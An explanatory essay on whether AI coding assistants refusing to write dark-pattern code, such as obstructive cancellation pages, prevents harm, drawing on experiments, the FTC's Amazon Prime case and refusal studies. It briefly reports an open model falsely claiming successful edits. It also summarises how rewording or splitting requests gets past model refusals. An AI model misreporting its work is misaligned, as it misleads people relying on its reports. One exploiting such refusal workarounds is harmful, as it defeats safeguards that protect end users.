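# Does it make a difference when an AI coding assistant refuses to write dark-pattern code?

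## What are dark patterns, and when does a refusal make a difference?

A dark pattern is an interface design that deceives, pressures or obstructs people into choices they would not otherwise make. Developers sometimes explicitly ask AI models to build one. For example, a developer who runs a subscription service might ask a coding assistant, an AI model that writes code on request, for a cancellation page with five screens. The developer wants a discount offer on each screen, a big "Keep my plan" button, and the link that ends the subscription in small grey type. The assistant can write the page, write it with a warning, offer a plain cancellation page instead, or refuse.

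The developer asks the assistant for the code and will deploy it. The end user, in this case a subscriber who wants to cancel, sees the page later and has no part in that conversation. This hardly matters in most coding jobs, because the developer and the end user want the same thing, such as a checkout that works. But the developer wants this cancellation page because every subscriber who gives up on the third screen keeps paying for something they had decided to stop buying.

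AI companies have had to decide what their models owe to such absent people. In Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution*, a document of January 2026 on how the company wants its Claude models to behave, Anthropic separates the people whose instructions a model should follow from the people whose interests it should only weigh. It compares the model to a contractor who builds what clients want but keeps to the safety codes that protect everyone else. The subscriber belongs with everyone else. (Anthropic's own term "user" means a person who types to the model, which in this example is the developer.)

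### Where the term comes from

Harry Brignull (2010) proposed the term "dark patterns" in the blog post *Dark Patterns*, while collecting examples for a conference talk. Designers already had a word, "antipattern", for bad design that comes from laziness or mistakes. Brignull wanted one for design that is carefully crafted, with a good grasp of psychology, to trick people. The first examples included low-cost airlines that put insurance in the customer's basket unasked, and email senders that make people log in with a long-forgotten password before they can unsubscribe. Brignull left out plain scams and looked for tricks by respectable businesses. Engadget's *'Dark Patterns' gives name and definition to scammy web design practices* (2010), which covered the talk that September, included services that are easy to join and nearly impossible to leave among the examples.

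Many writers, including Brignull, now prefer the term "deceptive design" to "dark patterns". One reason, according to *Theorizing Deception* (2024), is that "dark patterns" equates darkness with badness, and "dark" is also a common word for skin tone. Gray, Santos and colleagues (2024), in *An Ontology of Dark Patterns Knowledge*, kept "dark patterns" because they found no other term that covers coercion and manipulation as well as deception.

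By then, regulators were coining new names for tricks that academics had already named, and the field had so many lists that it was hard to tell which entries meant the same thing. Gray and colleagues merged ten lists, half of them from regulators and other public bodies, into one ontology, an ordered vocabulary of types and subtypes. It has three levels: five broad strategies, 25 angles of attack beneath them, and 35 specific ways of carrying them out on a screen. A cancellation trap, for instance, falls under the strategy of obstruction. Its angle of attack is the "roach motel", a situation that is easy to get into and hard to get out of, and one specific version is the "immortal account", which its owner cannot delete.

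The five strategies, with an example of each:

- Obstruction makes a task harder than it needs to be, so that people give up. A subscriber joins with one click but has to telephone during office hours to leave.
- Sneaking hides, disguises or delays information that would have changed someone's mind. A shop slips a warranty into the basket, and the customer notices it on the receipt.
- Interface interference gives some options an unfair advantage on the screen. "Accept all" is a bright button and "Decline" is pale text below it.
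- Forced action makes people do something extra before they can get what they came for. A visitor has to create an account just to see the delivery charge.
- Social engineering exploits common biases and the wish to do as others do. A clock counts down to the end of an offer, then starts again when the customer reloads the page.

One page can combine several of these. The developer's five screens are obstruction, and the small grey link is interface interference. If the link read "No thanks, I like paying more", it would be "confirmshaming", a form of social engineering. The categories also overlap in practice. *Deception at Scale* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2026) found cancellation pages that only let users pause their membership and classified them as forced action, though obstruction seems to fit as well.

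In 2010 Brignull had deliberate trickery in mind, but the definition of a dark pattern no longer requires intent. Gray and colleagues count any design that subverts, impairs or distorts people's ability to make autonomous and informed choices, whatever the designer intended. Under that definition, a page can contain a dark pattern even if the developer never thought of one and the model merely reproduced a layout that was common in its training data.

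Some dark patterns also depend on facts outside the code. Gray and colleagues classify a countdown timer as a dark pattern when the clock is fake, disappears or resets itself. A timer for a sale that really ends at midnight is not deceptive, but its code may be almost identical. An assistant that sees only the request often cannot tell which one it is writing, which is one source of over-refusal, the refusal of legitimate requests.

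### Code, conversation and agents

Researchers also apply the term to the way chatbots talk. *The Siren Song of LLMs* (2025) studies how people perceive and respond to dark patterns in language models. The worry is that a chatbot plays on rapport, or draws out more personal information than people meant to give. 404 Media's *New Study Reveals the Manipulative Dark Patterns of AI Chatbots* quotes researchers who consider such behaviour less predictable than a checkbox or an unsubscription flow. This is a separate problem from dark-pattern code, because the chatbot is manipulating the person it is talking to. With the cancellation page, the assistant may be candid with the developer. The deception is in the code, which works much the same way on every subscriber for as long as the page stays up, and which anyone with access can inspect.

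Dark patterns can affect AI systems too. *Investigating the Impact of Dark Patterns on LLM-Based Web Agents* (Ersoy, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that shop and browse on a person's behalf, and found that they fell for a dark pattern 41% of the time when it was the only one present. These agents use existing websites, while coding agents build new ones.

A coding agent is a coding assistant that plans, writes, tests and sometimes deploys software over many steps with little or no human input. According to Ersoy and colleagues, a web agent observes the page, plans the next action, carries it out, and repeats until the task is complete. A coding agent runs through a similar cycle with files and test results. Its work may get less human review than a simple assistant's. A developer who asks an assistant for a cancellation page can look at it before putting it online, but one who tells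 an agent to build a subscription site may get hundreds of files, with the cancellation page somewhere among them. The request may not even come from a person. Anthropic notes that some of its customers run automated pipelines in which Claude deals with no human user, and that one instance of Claude can give instructions to others.

### The counterfactual uplift of refusing

Whether a refusal makes a difference depends on what would have happened without it. The counterfactual uplift of refusing is the harm that occurs if the assistant helps, minus the harm that occurs if it refuses. As a formula:

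U = (P_help − P_refuse) × H

P_help is the probability that the developer deploys the dark pattern if the assistant writes the code. It is less than 1 because developers sometimes abandon projects, and colleagues or lawyers sometimes object. P_refuse is the probability that the developer deploys it anyway after a refusal, by writing the code by hand, rewording the request or using another assistant. H is the harm of deployment, which is the total money, time and personal data lost by all end users who visit the page. A refusal can change only the difference between the two probabilities in the brackets, so if they are equal, it prevents no harm, however large H is.

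The result depends heavily on how much a refusal lowers the probability. As a hypothetical example, suppose the cancellation page would cost subscribers $50,000 in unwanted fees over its lifetime, and that P_help is 0.90. If a refusal lowers the probability to 0.80, it prevents $5,000 of expected harm. If the developer can paste the request into a rival assistant and the probability falls only to 0.89, the refusal prevents $500.

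The word "uplift" comes from AI safety research, where people use it loosely. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) gives examples: a RAND paper applies the word to any gain in human performance from access to AI, the UK AI Safety Institute ties it to harmful tasks by bad actors, and OpenAI has used it for improvement from one model version to the next. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) comes closest to the formula above. It defines uplift as the risk once an AI assistant is available, with its safeguards in place, minus the risk that existed without it. The uplift of refusing needs a different baseline, a world in which the assistant and all its competitors exist and this assistant turns down this request. For any one page, that uplift will usually be much smaller than the difference coding assistants make as a whole.

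The formula also assumes that H is the same whether the assistant helps or refuses, but a developer who is refused may settle for a milder page or get a more harmful one from a less restrictive tool. The fuller version is P_help × H_help − P_refuse × H_refuse, which can be negative. Neither version includes the burden refusing places on the developer, which has to be weighed against any reduction in harm.

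Anthropic argues that a model's answers resemble policies more than individual choices, since many people send it much the same message, and suggests imagining 1,000 senders at once. For this cancellation page, that means comparing how many of 1,000 developers who ask for it would put it online if the assistant helped with how many would if it refused. The 0.01 difference in probability that looked negligible for one developer becomes a difference of ten websites.

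### The triviality argument and two replies

According to the triviality argument, a dark pattern is practically as likely to be built whether or not an assistant refuses to write it. A cancellation page with needless steps is a handful of forms and links that any web developer can write, and if one assistant declines, another will write it. So, on this argument, a refusal prevents nothing and only delays the developer. Anthropic accepts considerations of this type. It lists counterfactual impact, such as whether information is already freely available, among the factors that affect how heavily a model should weigh a possible harm, and it warns that an unhelpful answer is never automatically safe.

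One reply is that a calculation for a single request omits the wider effect of an assistant's defaults, meaning what it produces when the request leaves the choice open. Designers have long picked up dark patterns by copying successful sites. *Create a Fear of Missing Out* (Krauß, McGill and colleagues, 2025) suggests that language models may spread them further by replicating designs common in their training data. If so, what an assistant readily writes or refuses to write affects what many developers come to regard as a normal cancellation page.

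The other reply is that the triviality argument may not hold for coding agents. The argument assumes that a person who is refused will write the code some other way. When an agent builds the whole site, that person may not be paying attention to the cancellation page, and the first human to look at it may be a subscriber trying to cancel. Agents also produce interfaces in large numbers. On this view, the agent's refusal or objection may be the only check left.

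### Requested and unrequested dark patterns

Much of the dispute is about whether the developer or the assistant introduced the dark pattern. A requested dark pattern is one the developer explicitly asked for, like the five screens and the grey link. An unrequested dark pattern is one the assistant added when the developer asked only for a page or a business result. For example, neither "Build a page where subscribers can cancel" nor "help us lose fewer subscribers" is a request for a hidden link. Unrequested dark patterns are common enough to matter. Chen and colleagues had language models generate membership-cancellation components and found at least one dark pattern in 81.9% of them.

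Some requests fall in between. A developer who wants to make leaving feel "a little less tempting" might be content with one honest discount offer, or might be hinting at the grey link. Krauß and colleagues cite Brignull's view that honesty in interface design is a continuum, from pages that put the end user first, through practices that work against end users but keep the business viable, to deception that stays just within the law.

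Anthropic generally holds a model to a higher standard for what it does uninstructed than for what it does on instruction. It gives the example of a financial adviser, who is more culpable for moving a client's money into bad investments unprompted than for doing so because the client said to. By that reasoning, an assistant that hides the cancel link on its own initiative has done worse than one that hides it when told to, though the subscriber sees the same page in both cases.

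The counterfactual also differs between requested and unrequested dark patterns. A developer who asked for the grey link still wants it after a refusal, so the effect of refusing depends on how easily they can get it elsewhere. A developer who never had the idea will probably deploy whatever reasonable page the assistant writes. If the assistant leaves the dark pattern out, the probability that it reaches subscribers may drop close to zero, however easy the code would have been to write, because nobody was going to write it. The triviality argument could therefore be entirely right about requested dark patterns and still not apply to unrequested ones. Preventing unrequested ones requires changing what the assistant writes by default, since the developer has asked for nothing that it should refuse.

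## How much harm do dark patterns do, and what already restrains them?

For any one page, the harm H in the uplift formula is roughly the product of three numbers: how many people see the page, what share of them the dark pattern steers away from the choice they would otherwise have made, and how much each of those people loses. Experiments give a fair idea of the share. The number of viewers and the loss per person vary enormously between businesses, and the loss is hard to quantify when people lose privacy or time instead of money.

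### Experiments on people

The most direct evidence comes from *Shining a Light on Dark Patterns* (Luguri and Strahilevitz, 2021), which reports an experiment on nearly 2,000 American adults who thought they were answering a survey about privacy. The researchers offered them identity theft protection, free at first and then for a monthly fee, and varied how hard it was to decline. When people could simply accept or decline, 11.3% accepted. With mild dark patterns, the page marked acceptance as recommended, and anyone who wanted to decline had to click past it and give a reason. Acceptance rose to 25.8%. In the aggressive version, people who tried to decline also had to sit through screens about identity theft, each with a countdown, and then answer a confusingly worded question, and 41.9% accepted. Participants believed their own money was at stake, though the researchers charged nobody and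 explained the deception afterwards.

The mild version, then, changed the decisions of roughly 15 people in every 100, and the aggressive version roughly 31. The aggressive version also made people angry, with no comparable backlash against the mild one. A business that worries about its reputation therefore has a reason to choose the mild version, which still more than doubled sign-ups. Less educated participants were more susceptible to the mild version. Hidden information, trick questions and obstruction worked particularly well in a second experiment, which tested techniques separately.

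*SusBench* (Guo, Wolfe and colleagues, 2026) came closer to ordinary shopping by using a browser extension to insert dark patterns into the live pages of 55 real websites, where 29 people completed shopping tasks. Afterward, 25 of the 29 assumed that the websites themselves had put the dark patterns there. Participants avoided 67.5% of the dark patterns. They avoided every misleadingly prominent button, but only 44.1% of preselected extras and 17.6% of the designs that hid information. The group was small, young and well educated, and everyone shopped online at least once a week, so the general public might do worse.

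*Can Consumers Protect Themselves Against Privacy Dark Patterns?* (Kugler, Strahilevitz and colleagues) notes that some opponents of regulation argue that motivated consumers can and will protect themselves. The results above support this for tricks that people can see, such as a prominent button or a guilt-tripping link, but nobody can decline a fee that is hidden from them. If a cancellation page has five screens and a small grey link, the screens, which are a form of obstruction, probably do more harm than the link. In a separate test in *DECEPTICON* (Cuvin, Zhu and Yang, 2025), people fell for obstruction 44% of the time.

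Dark patterns also harm privacy. Guo and colleagues cite an experiment in which cookie banners without an opt-out button raised consent by more than 20 percentage points. But in the first of two experiments in *Dark and Bright Patterns in Cookie Consent Requests* (2025), most participants agreed to everything whether or not the banner contained a dark pattern. People see so many of these banners that they may have stopped making a decision. The second experiment used the same techniques to favour the privacy-friendly option, and more people chose it. So a banner's design can still affect choices a good deal, even among people who barely read it. This harm is harder to price than a financial loss, because someone who consents by accident may never find out what happened to their data.

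Wasted time is the least studied of the three losses, partly because experiments tend to record it as a success. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), one test site made people click through several confirmation screens, select a reason and enter a password before they could cancel a subscription. Completing every step was the only way to count as having avoided the dark pattern, so people who lost time to it were recorded as unharmed. Each person loses little time, but one unnecessary minute for each of a million subscribers adds up to nearly 17,000 hours. Reliable figures are scarce. In March 2026 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, was still asking for data on how long cancellations take, according to Kelley Drye's *FTC Relaunches Negative Option Rulemaking With New Questions, New Branding* (2026).

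### AI agents fall for the same designs

An AI agent that shops for someone can lose that person's money in much the same way, but how often it does so depends heavily on the test. Guo and colleagues gave five agents the same tasks as their human participants and found no statistically detectable difference overall between the agents and the people. The agents avoided between 62.4% and 68.3% of the dark patterns. In tests by Cuvin and colleagues, dark patterns steered most of the agents in around 70% of tasks, compared with 31% for people.

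*SusBench* and *DECEPTICON* both tested GPT-5, but used different software to connect it to the browser. It fell for about 32% of the dark patterns in *SusBench* and 71% in *DECEPTICON*, so differences between models cannot explain the gap. People fell for about a third in both. Cuvin and colleagues made *DECEPTICON*'s generated tasks harder after seeing how an agent handled them, which may explain some of the gap, although GPT-5 did almost as badly on their copies of real websites.

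Dark patterns also work on newer agents. Yang, Cheng and Xie (2026), in *Before Acting, Change the State*, tested an agent running GPT-5.6-Luna on the mock websites that Ersoy and colleagues had built. A single dark pattern succeeded 29.5% of the time, and when a page combined several, at least one succeeded 54.4% of the time. The researchers then added a defence that checks what each click would lead to before the agent makes it. For example, if someone is buying a water bottle and the shop adds a warranty to the basket without being asked, the defence removes the warranty before the agent clicks "Check out". With the defence, the success rates fell to 4.5% and 14.7%. Agents may eventually resist some dark patterns better than people do, but this protects only people who use an agent with such a defence.

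### The Amazon Prime case

The FTC's case against Amazon gives some idea of how much harm a dark pattern does when a large company leaves it in place for years, which experiments cannot show. In 2023 the agency sued Amazon over Prime, its paid membership, and accused it of signing up millions of people without their consent and making it hard for them to cancel.

The sign-up designs appeared during checkout. According to the FTC, shoppers saw numerous offers to join Prime at $14.99 a month, and the option to buy without joining was often harder to find. Sometimes the button that completed a purchase also started a recurring subscription but wasn't clearly labeled as doing so. One button for declining read "No, I don't want Free Shipping", an example of confirmshaming.

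Amazon reportedly called its cancellation process "Iliad", after Homer's long epic. Subscribers had to find the process, then go through pages that offered a discount, suggested turning off automatic renewal instead, or invited them to stay. Joining took one or two clicks, while leaving took four pages, six clicks and fifteen options, according to the FTC's complaint as Quartz reported it. The FTC alleged that Amazon's leadership slowed or rejected changes that would have made cancelling easier because those changes hurt the company's income.

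Amazon settled in September 2025, a few days into a jury trial, so the jury never ruled on these allegations. The company's own documents were damaging, however. In one, an employee or executive called leading people into unwanted subscriptions "an unspoken cancer". Under the settlement, the FTC announced, Amazon must:

- pay a $1 billion civil penalty, the largest ever in a case over an FTC rule violation
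- refund $1.5 billion to an estimated 35 million consumers, whom it had enrolled against their wishes or whose cancellations it had delayed
- show a clear button for declining Prime, and state the price, the renewal terms and how to cancel before people join
- let people cancel by the same method they used to sign up, without difficulty, cost or delay
- pay for an independent supervisor to check that the refunds go out properly.

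Amazon had paid more than $845 million in refunds by September 2026 and will continue paying until April 2027, according to the FTC. A revised order has raised the maximum refund from $51 to $200. The order covers people who joined Prime through one of the disputed pages, or tried and failed to cancel online, between June 2019 and June 2025. It excludes anyone who used more than 20 Prime benefits in any 12-month period after joining, presumably because they got some value from the membership.

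$1.5 billion divided among 35 million people is about $43 each, or less than three months of Prime. That figure comes from a settlement, not a measurement of losses, and someone who paid for a forgotten membership for years lost far more. But it allows a rough estimate of the harm a smaller site could do. If 10,000 people saw a sign-up page with dark patterns as effective as the mild ones in Luguri and Strahilevitz's experiment, about 1,450 of them would take a subscription they would otherwise have declined. At $43 each, they would lose about $62,000 in total.

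### What the law forbids, and whom it binds

The United States has no general federal law against dark patterns. The FTC relies mainly on two statutes, described in Mondaq's *FTC Seeks Comment On Updates To Negative Option Marketing Rule* (2026). The Restore Online Shoppers' Confidence Act (ROSCA) requires online sellers to disclose the main terms of a recurring charge, get the customer's express informed consent, and provide a simple way to stop paying. Section 5 of the FTC Act prohibits unfair or deceptive business practices in general, but the Supreme Court has ruled that the FTC cannot use it to obtain money. The Amazon case relied on both statutes.

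The FTC tried to go further in October 2024 with its "click to cancel" rule, which would have required sellers to make cancelling a subscription as easy as signing up. A federal appeals court struck the rule down on 8 July 2025, before it took effect, because the FTC had skipped a preliminary analysis that the law requires, as McDermott's *FTC seeks public input on revamp of Negative Option Rule* (2026) explains. The court did not rule on whether the idea was sound. Its decision restored a 1973 rule that covers only plans in which a seller announces a shipment and sends it unless the customer objects. In March 2026 the FTC started again by requesting public comment. It would still have to propose a text, take comments on it and adopt a final version.

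Some cities and states have their own rules against dark patterns. New York City's click-to-cancel rule took effect on 1 October 2026, as Hanford-Ostmann and Barrett (2026) reported in *NYC's click-to-cancel rule takes effect Oct. 1*. If a business uses dark patterns to get someone to agree to the use of their data, California's consumer privacy law does not count that agreement as consent.

The European Union has a more direct ban, but it applies only to online platforms. Article 25 of the Digital Services Act forbids them to design interfaces that deceive or manipulate their users, or otherwise impair their ability to make free and informed decisions. An online platform is a service that publishes material from its users, such as a social network or a marketplace, so a company selling its own subscriptions on its own website usually is not one. Article 25 also leaves out practices that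 the EU's older consumer and data protection laws already cover, so a cancellation trap will more often fall under those laws. The European Commission has been preparing a Digital Fairness Act that would address dark patterns more widely, and planned to propose it in late 2026. The European Parliament and member states would then have to agree on a text, so it does not yet bind anyone.

All of these rules apply to the business that shows people the interface. ROSCA covers sellers, Article 25 covers platforms, and California's rule covers the company that seeks the data. An AI company has to follow them on its own checkout page, but it does not become the seller when its coding assistant writes a cancellation trap for somebody else's site.

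Section 5 of the FTC Act is the most likely exception, because the FTC has sometimes argued that supplying others with the means to deceive is a deceptive practice. In 2024 it brought such a case against Rytr, an AI writing service that could produce fake customer reviews in bulk. Rytr settled, but the FTC set the order aside in December 2025. For now, the maker of a general-purpose coding assistant seems to face little legal risk from the dark patterns that developers build with it.

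### Is enforcement a better remedy than refusal?

One could argue that if the law already holds the deploying business responsible, regulators and courts should deal with dark patterns and a coding assistant need not get involved. Investigators can find out things an assistant cannot, such as whether a sale really ends when the countdown does, or what executives said privately about the cancellation page. They can also get people's money back.

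Another advantage of enforcement is that it can lower both P_help and P_refuse in the uplift formula, while a refusal can lower only P_refuse. A credible threat of a fine makes a developer less likely to deploy a dark pattern whether or not an assistant agrees to write it. Amazon's cancellation process, for example, dated from 2016, years before coding assistants were in common use, and Amazon had plenty of engineers. If an assistant had existed then and refused to write the pages, Amazon would almost certainly have put them up anyway, whereas the settlement binds the company no matter who writes the code.

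Enforcement misses many dark patterns. In 2024 the FTC and international consumer protection networks examined websites and apps and found at least one possible dark pattern in nearly 76% of them, and several in 67%, according to Ersoy and colleagues. Complaints to the FTC about subscriptions and similar recurring charges rose from at least 33 a day in late 2020 to more than 90 a day in 2025, a rate of over 30,000 a year, Kelley Drye reports. Between January 2025 and March 2026 the agency brought five lawsuits over such charges and reached six separate settlements. Crowell & Moring's *FTC Blog Updates* (2026) lists further cases for the autumn, including a suit against the company Toast.

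Enforcement is also slow. The last Amazon refunds will go out about eleven years after the company introduced the cancellation process. The penalties may not deter a large company much either. Amazon's subscriptions brought in more than $44 billion in the year before the settlement, according to Fortune (2025), so $2.5 billion is about three weeks of that revenue. Inside Retail's *Amazon fined $2.5 billion for duping Prime members* reports that Lina Khan, who chaired the FTC when it filed the case, called the sum "a drop in the bucket". The settlement may also have achieved little because, according to Ho of the Associated Press, Amazon said it only had to keep the sign-up and cancellation process it had already introduced in recent years. But the FTC says Amazon took no meaningful steps until it knew about the investigation. If that is right, enforcement led Amazon to change the pages well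 before it paid a fine.

These figures don't measure how common dark patterns would be without enforcement. The 2024 review counted possible dark patterns rather than proven violations, and many may be legal. Weak enforcement is also a reason to strengthen enforcement, which a coding assistant cannot do.

Even so, better enforcement would probably not reach every site. A federal agency that brings about a dozen cases in a year or so is unlikely to bring one against a small site that has cost its subscribers $62,000 in total. Subscribers who lost $43 each are unlikely to sue, and some will never notice the charge. A refusal is also most likely to make a difference at small sites like this, because their developers may not have a team of engineers to turn to.

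## Is the code so easy to write that refusing changes nothing?

A small site may have no engineers, but its developer may not need any if another assistant or a shop plugin can supply the same dark pattern within minutes. In full, the triviality argument has five steps:

1. The code for a dark pattern is easy to write.
2. A developer who wants the code and meets a refusal can easily get it elsewhere.
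3. So refusing prevents almost no harm.
4. Refusing has a cost, in developers' time and in legitimate requests that the assistant turns down by mistake.
5. So the assistant should help.

The argument can hold even if some developers give up after a refusal, as long as the harm this prevents is smaller than the downsides of refusing. It could also hold if the code were hard to write, because a developer may be able to install a finished tool instead of writing one.

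A defender can add that refusals mainly stop developers who say what the code is for. An assistant might refuse to write "a fake countdown", but a developer can ask for a ten-minute timer that starts when the page loads, then type "Sale ends in" above it. Ticket sites use the same kind of timer to hold a seat while the customer pays, so the request seems ordinary.

### How little code it takes

Many dark patterns come down to a line or two:

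- A pre-ticked box is an ordinary HTML checkbox with the attribute `checked` added. If the label reads "Add two-year warranty", customers who overlook the box buy the warranty.
- A resetting countdown takes a few lines of script. An honest timer counts down to a fixed date, while this one counts down to ten minutes after the page loaded, so every reload starts it again.
- A false stock message is a random number in a sentence. The script picks a number from 2 to 5 and prints "Only 3 left". "17 people are viewing this" works the same way with bigger numbers.
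- Confirmshaming requires no programming, only a different label on the link that declines the offer.
- The small grey link on a cancellation page is a colour and a font size.

The code for patterns like these is so easy to write that a professional could type it faster than they could explain the request to an assistant.

### What shops did before coding assistants

Shops were using dark patterns well before AI could code them. Mathur, Acar and colleagues (2019), in *Dark Patterns at Scale*, searched about 11,000 popular English-language shopping websites for these patterns. Their software opened product pages, put items in the basket and went on towards the checkout without buying anything, collecting about 13 million pieces of text. The researchers removed duplicates, grouped similar wording with a clustering algorithm, read through the groups for likely dark patterns, and checked the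 candidates on the sites themselves.

"Dark Patterns at Scale", a 2019 study of about 11,000 shopping sites, found 1,818 instances of dark patterns on 1,254 sites (11.1%). The most common were low-stock messages (632), countdown timers (393), notices about other customers' activity (313) and confirmshaming (169). The true share of sites was probably higher, because the method relied on text and could miss dark patterns that use colour or size. It also skipped home pages and account pages.

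Only some of these messages were false. To find out which, the researchers revisited sites every four hours for five days and inspected code. Of the 393 timers, 157 were deceptive because the clock either restarted with the same offer or ran out while the offer stayed. Twenty-nine activity notices were also false, and most of the sites responsible generated them at random. Of the 17 sites with false stock messages, 16 lowered the number on a fixed schedule and one picked a random number each time the page loaded.

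Some businesses obstruct customers without using any code. Mathur and colleagues found 31 sites with subscriptions that were easy to start and hard to cancel, often because customers who had joined online had to cancel by phone. An assistant can't prevent this by refusing to write a cancellation trap, because the business doesn't build a cancellation page.

These figures predate coding assistants. Developers would be in roughly the same position if every assistant refused every such request, so even universal refusal would leave many dark patterns in place. Popular sites, which are the most likely to employ programmers, were also more likely to have dark patterns.

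### Ready-made dark patterns

Many shops did not write the code themselves. Mathur and colleagues identified 22 outside suppliers of activity notices, such as "Abigail from Michigan just bought a new stereo system", and found their code on 1,066 of the shopping sites. Code from Beeketing, the most common supplier, was on 406. Many of the suppliers also offered countdowns or stock warnings. A shop with a supplier's code was not necessarily deceiving customers, since the notices could describe real sales.

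Two suppliers openly advertised plugins that create fake orders. One plugin, Boost, had a web page about this titled "Fake it till you make it". The supplier of the other, made for the popular shop system WooCommerce, promised fake orders for whichever products the shop owner selected. Eight of the 17 sites with false stock messages used scripts from outside suppliers, including add-ons for the e-commerce platform Shopify.

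Shop owners' use of outside suppliers supports the claim that a refused developer can go elsewhere. Even novices can do this, because installing a plugin takes no programming. But the shop owners' choice also suggests that help with easy code has value. They went to suppliers for code that a programmer could write in minutes, presumably because they could not write it or did not want to bother.

The supply of dark-pattern plugins can also shrink. Shopify temporarily removed Beeketing's "Sales Pop" plugin, which had let shops enter made-up sales data, as part of a crackdown on deceptive practices. Whether developers can get dark patterns elsewhere therefore depends partly on what other companies decide, and an assistant's refusal achieves more when those companies have stopped supplying them.

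### Rival assistants and open models

Many developers who are refused by one assistant can turn to another they already use. In a survey of coding-agent users reported in *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), 91.1% used at least two agents and 73.8% used at least three. For them, trying a second one may only mean opening another window. But the respondents were committed users who had worked with agents for a median of 12 months, and half used them every day. Someone building a first website may know only one tool and may be building the whole site inside it.

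Open-weight models are another option. Anyone can download and run them, and the company that trained one cannot control what people do with their own copies. In *Learning to Detect UI Principle Violations via Reinforcement Learning*, Mehta, Alse and colleagues (2026) gave one such model, Qwen3-VL-235B, clean web pages and told it to insert flaws, to create training material for a model that detects flaws. Five of the 19 types of flaw were dark patterns, such as a guilt-tripping link, a hidden fee or a subscription page with no visible way to cancel. The researchers produced roughly 10,000 pages, each with one to three confirmed flaws.

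The model was unreliable. It often added a comment that did nothing, or made a change too faint to notice, and still reported success. The researchers had to check every edit and retry failures up to three times. The failures they describe were faulty edits, not refusals. A professional would spot a botched edit at once. A novice might put it online, but it would do little harm because nobody could see it.

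### What assistants do when someone asks outright

The argument that refusing changes nothing because the code is easy to write depends on other assistants being willing to help. But no published study appears to have measured how often current assistants refuse an explicit request for dark-pattern code.

Existing tests of coding models focus on malicious code rather than dark patterns. Young and Moody (2026), in *Refusal Evaluation in Coding LLMs and Code Agents*, reviewed 13 public collections of prompts for testing whether models refuse to write malicious code. The collections concentrate on threats such as trojans, ransomware and phishing. The review included only tests of malicious software, a category that would not normally include a page with a fake countdown.

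Studies of dark patterns in AI-written code have mostly avoided explicit requests because they were about what models add unasked. Chen and colleagues gave models business goals, such as raising sales, and never asked for a dark pattern. Krauß and colleagues excluded participants whose prompts were too direct, including one who told ChatGPT to "force users sign up to the newsletter". They published the unfiltered data, so anyone can look up how the model responded. But the data can't be used to calculate a refusal rate, because the researchers also excluded people for incomplete submissions or for merely mentioning a button or a colour, and an unknown, probably small number of the excluded prompts asked for anything deceptive. The model was also GPT-4o, which is several generations old.

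Lin proposes a proper test in *Vibe-Coding or Vibe-Shifting?*, a research plan published in June 2026. Lin would ask three kinds of AI design tool for a cancellation flow that is "as difficult as possible" to get through. Each tool would produce 50 designs from that request and 150 from milder ones. The plan has no results yet.

The closest evidence on current models concerns fraud by chat. In *I Do Intend to Deliver*, Squire (2026) had ten models play a seller who offers free patio furniture and asks for a delivery fee in advance, a common scam in which the furniture never arrives. The instructions were to get the buyer to send the money, and they didn't use the word "scam". Another copy of the same model played the buyer. The sellers refused in 133 of 1,200 conversations. Grok 4.7 accounted for 120 of those refusals and refused every time, while the other nine models refused in 13 of 1,080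 conversations, or about 1%.

Some models protected buyers without refusing. Claude Opus 5.5 refused only three times, but in 88 of its 120 conversations it agreed that the buyer would pay nothing until delivery. Meta's Muse Spark stopped selling and warned the buyer in 55 conversations. Even so, the buyer paid in advance in 61% of all conversations. A coding assistant asked for a dark pattern could respond in a similar way, by writing code that works but leaves out the deception.

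The 1% figure does not carry over to code. Models might refuse a scam more readily than a pushy cancellation page, because a scam is plainly a crime. But a developer who asks for "a fake countdown" states the deception openly, which Squire's instructions did not. The large differences between models are probably a better guide, because other tests have found them too. In *It Lied to a Doctor to Buy Poison Ingredients* (2026), a study of agents that operate phones, GPT-5.4 refused 41.7% of fraud and scam tasks, while several open-source models refused none. In *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, asked models to persuade people on topics such as terrorism recruitment. OpenAI's GPT and Anthropic's Claude models almost never complied, but Gemini 3 Pro complied with nearly every request.

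Rewording a request can also help a developer get around a refusal. Young and Moody cite work in which splitting a malicious request over several messages changed refusal rates by as much as 50 percentage points. They also report, from their own unpublished tests of 13 coding models, that the models refused to discuss harmful topics more consistently than they refused to write the matching code, by 4.5 to 71.8 percentage points. If dark patterns follow the same trend, an assistant that explains why a fake countdown is wrong may still write the code for one.

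A determined developer who is refused once will probably succeed on the second or third attempt. This is an inference from similar cases, and it would be weaker if all the main assistants began to refuse.

### Patterns that take real work

Some dark patterns take much more than a line of script. The code for a five-screen cancellation flow has to identify the subscriber, apply a discount if they accept one, save their place if they leave halfway, and cancel future charges with the payment company if they reach the end. If that last step fails, the company keeps billing people who have cancelled, which invites the attention the developer wants to avoid.

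Most of this work is legitimate, however. An honest cancellation page needs the same connection to the billing system, and an assistant has no reason to refuse to build it. The developer can ask for a plain page that works, then add the extra screens by hand. The assistant has then done the difficult part, so refusing to write the easy extra screens removes very little of its help.

To pressure each visitor with the message most likely to work on them, a shop has to collect data about its visitors, predict their responses and choose a message while the page loads. Suppliers sell this too. Mathur and colleagues found that one supplier, Qubit, advertised activity notices tailored to people's preferences and backgrounds. A small shop may not be able to afford such a service, so an assistant that builds a rough version could make a real difference there.

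Businesses also tune designs by repeated testing, showing different versions to different visitors and keeping the one that sells most. The code for splitting visitors into groups is simple, but the tests need many visitors. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in sign-ups from 10% to 12%, at the usual 5% significance level, a site needs about 3,800 visitors for each version. A small site may take months to get that many, even with an assistant's help. A large site has enough visitors, but it usually also has engineers who can write the code themselves.

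This leaves a fairly narrow range of cases in which the dark-pattern code itself is hard to write and the developer has no other way to get it. Such cases exist, but most of the dispute is about fake timers and grey links, which are not among them.

### Professionals and novices

Adding the `checked` attribute, which preselects a checkbox, is trivial only for someone who knows where to put it. A person who has never edited a web page could no more do this than write a billing system. An assistant helps such a person far more than it helps a professional, so its refusal also hinders them more.

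The study by Krauß and colleagues offers limited evidence of how little skill a developer now needs. Of the 20 participants whose websites they analysed, one rated their own web-development experience as "novice" and two as "advanced beginner". All three got working pages from ChatGPT, as everyone else did. They did know some HTML and JavaScript, because the study required enough to open the files.

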